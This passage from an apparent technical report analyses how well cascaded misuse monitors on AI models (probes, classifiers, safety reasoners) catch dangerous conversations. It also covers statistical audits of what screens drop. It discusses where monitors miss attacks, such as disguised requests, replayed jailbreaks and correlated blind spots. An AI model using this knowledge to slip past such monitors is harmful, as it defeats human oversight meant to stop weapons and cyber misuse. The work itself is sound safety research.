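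| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers found vulnerabilities in the first cascade about as often as in the exchange classifier alone, at roughly 0.009 per thousand queries. This is encouraging, but it rests on only two vulnerabilities in one system and five in the other, so the cascade's true rate could be anywhere from about one-sixth to ten times the exchange classifier's rate. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments to testers between the two rounds. The screen accounts for only part of the lower cost, since a more efficient reviewer produces a threefold saving by itself.

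The version with the probe also changes how the two stages combine. In a simple cascade, the reviewer's verdict replaces the screen's. Here, the final score of an escalated exchange is

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × reviewer's score

where a positive score means that harm is more likely than not. If the probe gives 4 and the reviewer gives −4, the final score is 0.4. A confident reviewer therefore can't clear an exchange that the probe is equally confident about, which reduces the risk that a reviewer will overrule a correct screen. It does nothing for the exchanges that the probe drops.

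In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran this cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole cascade would have refused 0.05%. If the same rates applied to the 10 million conversations in the worked example, the reviewer would read 550,000 a day and the company would refuse 5,000. At most 100 of those could be dangerous, so at least 98% of the refusals would be false alarms. A company might accept that many false alarms when blocking responses, since users can rephrase their questions, but investigators would struggle with 5,000 cases a day.

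The closest figure to a recall measurement for the probe comes from a test on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers. Used alone, with its cutoff set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. It may have recognised fewer than the other 98.6%, because an attack can also fail when the model gives a useless answer. When the probe is used as a screen, its cutoff is far lower, so it should miss fewer attacks.

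The same test supports the earlier point about combining different kinds of evidence. The probe and the exchange classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than two language-model classifiers did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the exchange classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. When the probe also selected which exchanges to escalate, the cascade beat the exchange classifier with about a hundredth of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the average using the test data, which usually makes results look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well.

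### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's screen, described earlier, is broader than Anthropic's because it checks only a message's topic, not whether the user is seeking forbidden help. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs probes on the model's activations while it writes. If the activations suggest that a harmful response is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has cleared it. The safety reasoner then judges the conversations that the screen or the probes escalate.

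In its July 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave recall figures for the complete cascade on its test set of hard cases.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Responses | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

Each overall figure is higher than both figures above it, so it cannot be their average. A case presumably counts as found if the monitor flags either the prompt or the response, which makes this a parallel test, as described earlier. If misses on prompts and responses were independent, overall recall would be 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity. The reported figures are four points lower in biology and 14 points lower in cybersecurity.

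If all three rows cover the same cases, the monitor missed 20.2% of the cybersecurity responses and missed both the prompt and the response in 19.4% of cases. When it missed a response, it had therefore nearly always missed the prompt too. In biology, it caught the prompt in about half of the cases where it missed the response. Checking the prompt as well as the response therefore helps much less in cybersecurity, possibly because both read like ordinary security work.

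The figures do not show which stage lost the missing cases. For cybersecurity, an overall recall of 80.6% could come from a screen with 99% recall and a safety reasoner that catches 81.4% of what it receives, or from a screen with 85% recall and a reasoner that catches 94.8%. OpenAI should improve the reasoner in the first case, but doing so would help little in the second, where the screen loses most of the missed cases. Overall recall cannot exceed the screen's recall, so the screen must have kept at least 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Its easier task suggests that it kept considerably more, particularly in cybersecurity, where the topic is usually plain even when it is hard to judge whether the work is permitted.

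A separate test of the reviewer would help settle this if it reported recall. The Safety Reasoner resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI has published for others to use. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares the published models and the internal Safety Reasoner with general-purpose models by giving them several policies at once. A model gets credit for a text only if it gives the correct answer under every policy. This measure is demanding, but it counts a missed danger and a false alarm as the same error, so it does not show recall.

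OpenAI's test set also makes the recall figures hard to apply elsewhere. Experts checked the examples, which is better than using another model's verdicts, but recall depends on the mixture of real, investigated and synthetic cases. For example, a monitor that catches 90% of synthetic cases and 70% of borderline real ones has 80% recall on a test set with equal numbers of each and 86% on one that is four-fifths synthetic. Neither figure would describe the monitor's recall on a day's traffic, where the mixture is unknown.

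The way a company finds its test cases can also introduce bias. OpenAI has described a method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find useful data for safety evaluations. LASER is also a cascade, which makes sense when interesting conversations are rare. But if a company built its test set this way, the set would leave out conversations that the simple classifiers ranked low, and a production screen that misses similar conversations would appear better than it is.

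OpenAI kept the two-tier design and the same kinds of test case for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and found that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's. The Astra report also includes an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

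The 66.2% is far below the 94.8% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6's biology monitor. Both figures can be correct, because SecureBio counted refusals by the model as well as blocks by the monitor, and used its own judgement of what a model should refuse. A monitor that perfectly enforced OpenAI's policy would still fail SecureBio's test on any requests that the policy permits but SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. Recall depends on which items are counted as dangerous, and in biology the experts' lists of those items may differ more than the monitors do.

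### A probe for cyber misuse

The most detailed recent figures are for a probe without a reviewer. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe they trained for Beam, a large model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and retains information from earlier in the session, so its score for each token can reflect the user's earlier requests. On a server with 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by 4.8%, or by 0.6% when it ran on an extra graphics card.

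The test of the probe covered 6,282 sessions in which AI agents did computer work, 2,828 of which contained something harmful. Using cutoffs chosen beforehand, the probe caught 80.2% of the harmful sessions when set to flag at most 1% of harmless ones, and 94.1% when set to flag at most 5%. Its recall therefore depends heavily on how many harmless sessions the company is willing to escalate.

Recall also varied with the source of the sessions.

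| Source | Harmful caught, stricter cutoff | Harmful caught, looser cutoff | Harmless flagged, looser cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks by an automated tester | 92.1% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 72.7% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan (a security company) | 77.0% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake (a data supplier) | 93.2% | 98.1% | 9.6% |

At the stricter cutoff, the probe missed 8% of the harmful synthetic sessions and 27% of the harmful deployment sessions, even though its training data included deployment sessions. A company that tested only on attacks it had generated itself would have underestimated the probe's miss rate by more than a factor of three. Kramár and colleagues concluded from their work on Gemini that a probe needs both a suitable design and diverse training data to handle unfamiliar kinds of traffic. The deployment sessions in Alfano and colleagues' test aren't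 a random sample of use, since about 45% of them contained something harmful.

The probe flagged much less ordinary work than its cutoffs might suggest. Alfano and colleagues ran it on 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users, and it flagged only 0.56% at the looser cutoff. If this rate and the 92.5% recall on deployment data held in the worked example, the probe would escalate 56,000 harmless conversations a day and catch 92 or 93 of the 100 dangerous ones, which is better than the screen assumed there. But combining the two rates is optimistic, because security professionals produce many harmless conversations that look more suspicious than ordinary coding. At the same cutoff, the probe flagged 5.7% of 750 harmless cybersecurity questions from a public test. It caught 78.7% of the test's 1,000 harmful requests, which were single requests rather than long sessions like those it was trained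 on.

The probe first flagged 279 of the 2,828 harmful sessions before the first harmful passage, 1,586 during it and 795 after it. It never flagged the other 168. Its recall was therefore 94%, but it flagged at most 66% of the harmful sessions in time to interrupt the first harmful passage. This timing doesn't matter when searching stored logs, but it makes the lower figure more relevant for blocking.

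Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already got past Beam's other safeguards. Without the probe, 8.27% of all attempts had succeeded. The probe flagged most of these by the end of the response, leaving 0.56%. The reduction was proportionally smaller when counted by forbidden goal, which matters to an attacker who needs only one working attack. Before the probe, at least one attack had succeeded for 77 of 88 goals, and for 16 of the 88, the probe missed at least one successful attack.

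All the recall figures on the main test set depend on labels from a language model, which divided each session into passages and answered a series of policy questions about each one. If the possible answers led to different labels, the passage was left unlabelled and excluded from the results. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the passages that are hardest to judge. The researchers also looked at passages that the probe had flagged but the model had labelled harmless, in sessions that also contained labelled harm. Many of these passages appeared to be harmful, so some of the probe's apparent false alarms were labelling errors.

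The labels also favour the probe in comparisons with other models. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages at the looser cutoff, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model asked for one quick verdict per passage, detected 72.7%. The probe was trained on over a million passages labelled by the same procedure as the test passages, so part of its advantage may come from predicting that procedure's labelling patterns. On the public test of single requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

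Alfano and colleagues did not test a cascade, but the formula for overlapping misses gives upper and lower limits on its recall. At the looser cutoffs, the probe caught 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%, so a cascade would catch between 86.7% and 92.6%, depending on how much their misses overlap. At the stricter cutoffs, where they caught 80.2% and 64.9%, it would catch between 45.1% and 64.9%. A company that adds a reviewer can tolerate a looser screen, and these figures suggest that it should use one. They also suggest that a general-purpose model with a short prompt may be worse at identifying harmful sessions than the probe it is supposed to check.

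### The published figures side by side

The recall figures in the table are not comparable, because each has a different target and a different ground truth. Only the first is a screen's recall measured inside a working cascade.

| System | Screen | Reviewer | Share escalated | Published result | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to users' beliefs, values and actions (Sharma and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.6% in the test, 7.4% in the main run | Screen recall 88.3% | The reviewer's own ratings |
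| Biological weapons, 2025 (Cunningham and colleagues) | Probe or retrained last layer | Large classifier | Varied | No significant loss in average recall, at under a tenth of the cost | Synthetic and red-team prompts |
| Weapons, first cascade, 2026 (Cunningham and colleagues) | Small language model | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 10% | Screen flags "the vast majority" | Internal red-team examples |
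| Weapons, second cascade, 2026 (Cunningham and colleagues) | Probe | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged with the probe | 5.5% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries | Paid testers' attacks |
| GPT-5.6 misuse monitor (OpenAI) | Topic classifiers | Safety reasoner | Not stated | End-to-end recall 94.8% in biology, 80.6% in cybersecurity | Hard cases checked by experts |
| Cyber misuse on Beam (Alfano and colleagues) | Probe | None | None (flags 0.56% of harmless coding sessions) | Recall 94.1% of sessions, 92.5% on deployment data | Labels from a language model |

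## Measuring what the screen dropped

Two lawyers defending a large company needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each question in their case. Their paralegals searched almost 40,000 documents with IBM's full-text search system and revised each search until the lawyer who requested it confirmed in writing that the results met this target. Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed (*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, 1985). Across 40 requests, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents on average.

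The lawyers could judge a search only by the documents it returned, so they couldn't tell how many relevant ones it had missed. On average, 79% of the returned documents were relevant. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the collection were relevant, so a useful random sample of the whole collection would have been too large to read. Blair and Maron instead sampled the parts where they expected to find relevant documents, and had the lawyers judge the samples without knowing that these weren't search results. They didn't count relevant documents elsewhere, so even the 20% recall estimate is probably too high.

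An AI company that sees only its reviewer's catches can't work out how many dangerous items its screen dropped, however well it analyzes those catches. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this. Suppose an auditor knows the true label of every escalated item and the screen's decision on every item. The auditor would see the same data whether none or all of the dropped items were dangerous. Any upper limit on the misses that is valid in both cases must therefore allow for every dropped item being dangerous. To get a tighter limit, someone has to look at dropped items.

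### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when only patients with a positive test get a definitive examination. Recall calculated from the examined patients is then too high, an error called verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients scanned for cancer. Most of those with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

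| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each row to everyone in that row. With abnormal scans, 50 of 75 biopsies found cancer, which suggests 67 cancers among all 100 patients. With normal scans, 5 of 40 did, which suggests 50 among 400. The general formula is

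corrected recall = *n₁q₁* / (*n₁q₁* + *n₀q₀*)

where *n₁* and *n₀* are the numbers of items that the test flagged and did not flag, and *q₁* and *q₀* are the shares of positives among the checked items in each group. Here it gives 67/117, or 57%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three tests at once, which would suit a screen built from several classifiers.

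The correction assumes that only the test result affects who gets checked. This assumption fails in a hospital if doctors also order biopsies for patients who look ill, and in AI logs if a company learns of a missed conversation from a journalist or the police. Such a find proves that the screen missed something, but the company can't use it to estimate how many other conversations were missed, because nobody knows what share of similar conversations would have come to light this way. Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem by having their reviewer rate every conversation in their test, regardless of the screen's result.

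The corrected figure also depends heavily on a few cases. Corrected recall would have been 87% if the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found one cancer instead of five, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a published 435-participant study of a test for cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected recall of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

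For an AI company, one case can change the estimate even more. In the worked example, the screen escalates 90 dangerous conversations and drops ten, along with about 9.9 million harmless ones, so its true recall is 90%. Checking a random 1% of the dropped conversations can't produce an estimate near that figure. The company has a 90% chance of finding no dangerous conversations and concluding that recall is 100%. If it finds one, the correction counts it as 100, and estimated recall is 47%.

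### The elusion test

Lawyers call a review of a random sample of the dropped documents an elusion test. Reviewers count the relevant documents in the sample, estimate from that how many relevant documents were dropped in total, and use the estimate to calculate recall. This calculation is the Begg–Greenes correction for the case where reviewers have checked every document above the cutoff.

Suppose the AI company reads a million of its 9.9 million dropped conversations. At five cents a review, this costs $50,000, ten times the company's daily review bill. The table lists the possible results when the screen's true recall is 90%, assuming the company judges every conversation correctly.

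| Dangerous conversations in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated screen recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 100% | 71% to 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 90% | 62% to 99.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 82% | 56% to 97% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 75% or less | 51% to 94% (for 3) |

The most likely result is a single find, which is compatible with anything from a poor screen to a nearly perfect one. (The upper limit of 99.7% refers to the screen's long-run recall. On that particular day, one known miss already limits recall to 90 in 91, or 98.9%.)

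Elusion tests work better in lawsuits because relevant documents are much more common there than dangerous activity is in deployment logs. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives a worked example in which a sample of 1,078 discarded documents contains three relevant ones, which puts recall between 83% and 99%. In a dispute over a court-ordered search, a ruling on FindLaw describes a sample of 2,397 discarded documents that contained two relevant ones.

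Judging the sample correctly is also harder in AI logs. A reviewer with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 of the million sampled conversations, and people would need about 83 hours to check the flags at five minutes each. Wrongly confirming just one could lower estimated recall from 90% to 82%. Reviewers may also be biased if they know that the whole sample came from the rejected pile. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm therefore prefers to sample the whole collection, so that a shift in the reviewers' standards affects found and missed documents alike.

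An elusion test also leaves out the second stage's mistakes. In the original example, the reviewer catches 81 of the 90 dangerous conversations it receives and wrongly clears nine. A company that knows about the 81 catches and correctly estimates that the screen dropped ten would calculate a recall of 81/91, or 89%. End-to-end recall is 81/100, or 81%, because the nine that the reviewer cleared also count as misses.

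In legal review this gap can be large. According to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a study by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026 found no relevant documents in an elusion sample, which implied 100% recall. A blinded expert who read a random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%, mostly because human reviewers had rejected relevant documents that the software had shown them. The article's author advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests, but judges in two large US cases have also refused to accept elusion samples alone and ordered separate samples of the documents that reviewers accepted, those they rejected and those they never read. An AI company could divide its logs in the same way.

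### How large a sample has to be

The usual rule in legal review is that a tight estimate of recall needs about 385 relevant documents. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, define tight as a margin of five percentage points with 95% confidence. The number comes from a standard formula, in which *R* is recall and *e* is the margin of error:

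relevant items needed = 1.96² × *R*(1 − *R*) / *e*²

A random sample must contain about 38,500 documents to include 385 relevant ones if prevalence is 1%, and 38.5 million if prevalence is one in 100,000. The larger sample is nearly four days of the example company's traffic and would cost $1.9 million.

Dimm points out that 385 is the worst case, when recall is 50%. If recall is around 90%, the formula gives 138 relevant items, or 13.8 million conversations. Sampling only the dropped conversations and relying on the reviewer for the rest saves little, because the screen drops 99% of the traffic.

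Some legal teams use a sample of 2,399 documents for every elusion test. Yang and colleagues call this an "odd fixation" and trace it to the sample size needed to estimate elusion within two percentage points. For a company with 9.9 million dropped conversations, two percentage points is 198,000 conversations, so the estimate would be too imprecise to show whether ten dangerous ones were among them.

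Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also worked out whether a more ingenious audit could manage with fewer labels. They considered audits that choose each item in the light of earlier results and may stop at any time. If there are *N₀* dropped items and the audit must rule out *m* or more misses, the number of dropped items it has to check is, on average, at least

(1 − β − δ) × *N₀* / *m*

where δ is the accepted chance of wrongly giving a pass and β is the chance of failing a screen that missed nothing. The proof hides *m* dangerous items at random among the dropped ones. An audit that checks too few will often touch none of them, and it then has to reach the same conclusion as if they didn't exist.

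Suppose a company wants to rule out ten or more misses among 9.9 million dropped conversations, with both error rates at 5%. An audit that is valid wherever the misses are must check at least 891,000 conversations on average, even if the screen missed nothing. A plain random sample needs about 2.6 million, so a better audit of this kind can reduce that number by at most about two-thirds. To check far fewer, the company has to assume something about where the misses are or what they look like.

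### Reading more near the cutoff

Under the bell-shaped score distributions assumed earlier, eight of the ten missed conversations are among the 500,000 that scored just below the cutoff, and the other two are among the remaining 9.4 million. The company can therefore read a larger share of the first group. To correct for the uneven sampling, it counts each dangerous conversation it finds as one divided by that conversation's chance of being selected. A conversation that had a 1 in 2 chance counts as two, and one that had a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

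| Score | Dropped | Dangerous | Conversations read | Weight of each find | Typical number of finds | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cutoff | 500,000 | 8 | 250,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Lower | 9,400,000 | 2 | 94,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The company reads 344,000 conversations, about a third as many as in the elusion test, and typically estimates eight misses, for a recall of 90/98, or 92%. But about one time in 50, the sample includes one of the two low-scoring conversations, so the estimate jumps to 108 misses and estimated recall falls to 45%. The method is right on average only because these rare overestimates of the misses offset a slight underestimate the rest of the time.

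The company can't dismiss such a result as a fluke, but not getting one isn't very reassuring either. If the audit finds nothing dangerous among 94,000 low-scoring conversations, the whole low-scoring group could still contain as many as 300 dangerous ones, which would put recall at 23%. The usual estimate of 92% is therefore trustworthy only if low-scoring conversations really are safe, which is much of what the audit was supposed to find out.

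A less lopsided sample gives a more accurate estimate. If the company reads one in five conversations near the cutoff and one in 40 of the rest, it reads about the same number in total, but each dangerous conversation it finds among the low-scoring ones counts as 40 instead of 100. Under the same assumptions, the estimate is about as accurate as one from a purely random sample of 825,000 conversations, compared with 460,000 for the more lopsided sample.

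*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoStop, a document review method that varies each document's chance of selection gradually with its rank. AutoStop needs about 20 gigabytes of memory for 15,000 documents, and its memory use grows with the square of the collection's size. For 9.9 million conversations, it would need nearly nine million gigabytes, so a company would have to use a few broad score bands instead or split its logs into many small parts.

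Banks use a simpler version, called below-the-line testing, to check their software for detecting money laundering. If a rule raises an alert for weekly cash deposits above $10,000, investigators also examine a sample of cases between, say, $8,000 and $10,000. If many turn out to be suspicious, the bank lowers the cutoff. This is a sensible way to decide whether to move a cutoff slightly, but it doesn't measure recall, because someone who launders money through property sales won't appear just below a cutoff for cash deposits.

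How strongly misses cluster near the cutoff has to be measured, and the bell curves may overstate it. In a study of a related problem, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) had two language models answer 5,694 test prompts five times each, then ranked the prompts that had produced no unsafe answer by their predicted risk. In a further 150 answers per prompt, the top-ranked 10% accounted for 25.4% of the prompts that now failed for one model and 18.7% for the other, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. If a screen's misses were spread like this, only two or three of the ten missed conversations would be in the top tenth of the dropped pile.

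Reviewers can also estimate the misses from the scores alone, without extra reading. Yang and colleagues add up the predicted probabilities of relevance for the unread documents and treat the sum as the number missed. In their tests, stopping rules based on this sum came close to a range of recall targets. In AI logs, however, the sum would include 9.9 million tiny probabilities. If these were too low by one in a million on average, the estimate would be short by about ten dangerous conversations, which is all of the misses. Checking a model's calibration that finely would require the large sample that the method was meant to avoid.

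### Planting known positives

A company can get around the rarity of dangerous conversations by planting its own in the traffic and counting how many the screen escalates. A hundred planted conversations contain as many positives as a day of real traffic, and the company knows where they all are. If it runs them through the whole cascade, it can also measure end-to-end recall, including any losses from software faults or an overloaded queue.

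This method grew out of the Target rule, which Cormack and Grossman devised for legal document review. One team reads random documents until it has found ten relevant ones, which it keeps secret from the team doing the main review. The main team may stop once it has independently found all ten. The rule gives a sound guarantee because the ten are a random sample of the real relevant documents. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, finding ten this way would mean reading about a million conversations.

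An AI company would have to get its planted conversations more cheaply. It can't just reuse the conversations it has already caught, because the screen escalated all of them. It can have experts write new ones or have a model reword old ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to calculate a guarantee from reworded items, but it covers only the kind of rewording the auditor specified in advance.

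The result is therefore only as accurate as the planted misuse is realistic. Suppose a screen escalates 95% of the planted conversations. If half of real misuse uses a disguise the test writers never thought of, and the screen catches only 55% of that half, its real recall is 75%. Planting more conversations would narrow the margin of error around 95% but wouldn't move the estimate closer to 75%. The gap may well be about this large in practice, since Alfano and colleagues' probe missed 27% of harmful sessions from deployment but only 8% of synthetic ones.

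### Using a second screen to count the misses

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If 90% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 90% of the fish. With two screens, the equivalent estimate is

recall of screen A = conversations caught by both / conversations caught by B

Suppose screen A catches 90 dangerous conversations, screen B catches 80, and 72 are caught by both. Screen A's estimated recall is then 72/80, or 90%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The estimated total number of dangerous conversations is 90/0.9, or 100. If screen B has the same false positive rate as screen A, the company reads at most 100,000 extra conversations, a tenth as many as in the elusion test, and gets a much narrower interval.

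This saving depends on the two screens missing conversations independently, because shared misses inflate the recall estimate. If both screens miss the same disguised requests, screen A might have caught all 80 of the conversations screen B found, and its estimated recall would be 100% even though its true recall is still 90%. An overlap of 76 would give an estimate of 95%. Using different evidence for the second screen helps, as it does with classifiers run in parallel, but both screens can still miss the same careful user.

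With more than two classifiers, a company could use Chao's estimator, which Bron and colleagues adapted to document review. In its simplest form, it is

estimated misses = *f₁*² / (2*f₂*)

where *f₁* is the number of dangerous items that exactly one classifier caught and *f₂* the number that exactly two caught. If many items were caught only once, others probably escaped altogether. With 12 items caught once and 18 caught twice, the estimate is four misses. When some items are harder to catch than others, the formula gives a minimum number of misses instead of an unbiased estimate.

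Bron and colleagues' stopping rule, which is based on this estimator, performed well on several datasets in simulated reviews of scientific literature. In such collections, between under 1% and 35% of documents are relevant, so these reviews had far more relevant items to base an estimate on than a misuse team would. Misuse of a kind that no classifier recognises is a more serious problem, because it adds nothing to either count and so doesn't change the estimate.

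### Certifying a recall target

A company may only need to show that recall exceeds some minimum. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* gives a rule for this using a random sample of relevant documents. To certify 80% recall with 95% confidence, the review must find enough of the sampled documents that a process with 80% recall would do as well at most 5% of the time. The last column of the table gives the chance that a screen whose true recall is 90% would pass.

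| Positives in the sample | Number that must be found | Chance that a screen with 90% recall passes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 23% |
| 22 | 21 | 34% |
| 50 | 45 | 62% |
| 158 | 135 | 97% |

With 14 positives, a pass is valid evidence, but a good screen will usually fail. A larger sample can also waste labels. With 21 positives, the test still allows no misses, so it is harder to pass than with 14, while with 22 it allows one. The table also applies to planted positives, as long as the company claims recall only on conversations like those it planted.

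A company whose screen fails a test may be tempted to adjust the screen and retest until it passes. Each retest gives an inadequate screen another chance to pass by luck. In a version of the test popular in legal document review, reviewers accept a result only if a random sample of the discarded documents contains nothing relevant. At the example's prevalence, Dimm's formula requires a sample of about 1.2 million conversations to give a screen with exactly the required 70% recall only a 2.5% chance of passing. If the company repeated this test every week for a year, a screen that stayed at 70% recall would have a 73% chance of passing at least once. A screen with 90% recall would fail any single test 71% of the time, which adds to the temptation to retest.

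The bias also arises when a company checks its estimate continuously and stops at the first good result. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* demonstrates this with a large collection in which every document is relevant and the target is 50% recall. If reviewers stop as soon as they have found five of ten sampled documents, their true recall averages about 45%, because they tend to stop when they have found a larger share of the sample than of the rest of the collection.

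Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari let a company use the labels from a failed audit to improve its screen, but require new labels to certify the improved version, because otherwise the company would be testing the screen on the same examples used to improve it. Even with new labels, each further test gives the screen another chance to pass by luck. If the company plans 52 weekly tests and wants a total error of 2.5%, it has to divide that error among them, which roughly doubles the size of each sample.

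Dimm offers a way to test recall repeatedly with fewer relevant items. To separate recall above 75% from recall below it, his procedure starts with 25 random relevant items. The review passes if it found at least 24 of them and fails if it found at most 14. Otherwise, the sample grows to 50, 100, 200 and finally 400, with limits fixed in advance for each step. The full procedure has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a review with recall below 70% or failing one above 80%. If true recall is 90%, it needs about 50 relevant items on average instead of 400. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, finding 50 random positives still requires 5 million conversations, so the procedure is far more practical with planted positives.

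### Conformal guarantees

Conformal risk control is a newer way to choose a cutoff with a guarantee attached. It uses labelled examples and needs no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. If a company has *n* labelled dangerous conversations and a cutoff chosen by this method drops *k* of them, the expected share of future dangerous conversations that it drops is at most

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

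If the company has 99 examples and sets the cutoff low enough to keep them all, the expected loss is at most 1%. This is an average over all the sets of examples the company might have collected, and the cutoff from any one set may lose more. If a fixed cutoff keeps all 99 examples, the company can be 95% confident that the cutoff's recall is at least 97%, but not that it is as high as 99%.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, extend the approach to several stages. In their cascades, a cheap model answers a question if it is confident enough and otherwise passes it to a more expensive one. They limit the share of all questions that get a wrong accepted answer and divide that limit among the stages. If a stage accepts its answers to ten of 100 questions and two are wrong, it uses two percentage points of the limit. They use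 separate data to set the cutoffs, choose between versions and certify the chosen one, and switch to a fallback if any stage fails. In tests on three benchmarks, every stage passed with a total limit of 45%, which is very loose for safety monitoring.

Without changes, this guarantee would be as worthless for AI logs as Pona and colleagues' accuracy guarantee, because both are based on errors across all items, nearly all of which are harmless. The company would have to calculate the risk among dangerous conversations alone, so it would again need a representative set of them.

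The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping calibration examples with future cases would not change any of the probabilities. Pona and colleagues' guarantee of a review budget needs a similar assumption, but a company can meet that one more easily by calibrating on last week's ordinary traffic. For recall, the dangerous conversations the company has collected would have to resemble the ones it has never noticed.

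### Concealed controls in a health benchmark

Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, put several of these ideas into practice on a small scale. They wanted to find every conversation about mental health in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 test conversations on medical subjects. Their procedure had five steps:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as the screen. It escalated 641 conversations and dropped 4,359.
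2. Three clinicians reviewed the 641 together with 150 of the dropped conversations, in random order and without knowing which were which.
3. If a majority of the clinicians judged more than 5% of these concealed controls relevant, the team would search the dropped pile again. They judged nine relevant, or 6.0%.
4. The team worked out from the nine what the screen had overlooked and wrote new instructions. A second model applied these to the other 4,209 dropped conversations and picked out 81.
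5. The clinicians reviewed the 81 with 25 new controls. They added 14 conversations to the collection and judged one control relevant, or 4.0%, so the search ended.

Concealing the controls was a good precaution because it kept the clinicians from applying a different standard to rejected conversations. Using the misses to write new instructions also gave the second search a better chance of finding similar cases than lowering a cutoff would have.

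The 5% trigger, however, limits elusion, so recall could still be quite low. If 6% of the 4,359 dropped conversations were relevant, the screen had missed about 260. The clinicians had accepted 587 of the conversations it escalated, so its recall was about 69%, with a margin of error that puts it between roughly 55% and 83%. The second search then recovered only 14 of the estimated 250 relevant conversations that remained.

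The final check was too small to tell whether the search had helped. If 6% of the pile were still relevant, 25 controls would have contained at most one relevant conversation 55% of the time. The procedure also repeats a test until it passes, and the second sample was much smaller. Flathers and colleagues acknowledge that some relevant conversations probably remain, but a few omissions do little harm in a benchmark of 610 conversations.

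About one HealthBench conversation in eight concerned mental health, so 150 random controls were enough to reveal misses. In the AI company's dropped logs, only about one batch of that size in 6,600 would contain a dangerous conversation. The company could still hide controls in its reviewers' ordinary work, but it would have to choose most of them from just below the cutoff and plant others itself. It could then rewrite the screen's instructions around whatever those controls had in common, as the clinicians' team did with its nine misses.

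## Messages, conversations and accounts

A company that knows what share of dangerous conversations its screen escalates still doesn't know what share of dangerous people it notices. Someone working towards an attack will probably have several conversations about it, and one escalated conversation may lead the reviewer to the whole account. Suppose a screen catches 50% of dangerous conversations and an actor (a person or group with one aim) has ten of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that the screen catches at least one is

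1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%

If the screen catches either all ten or none, the chance is only 50%. A test that counts conversations would give 50% recall in both cases. The table adds two cases in between.

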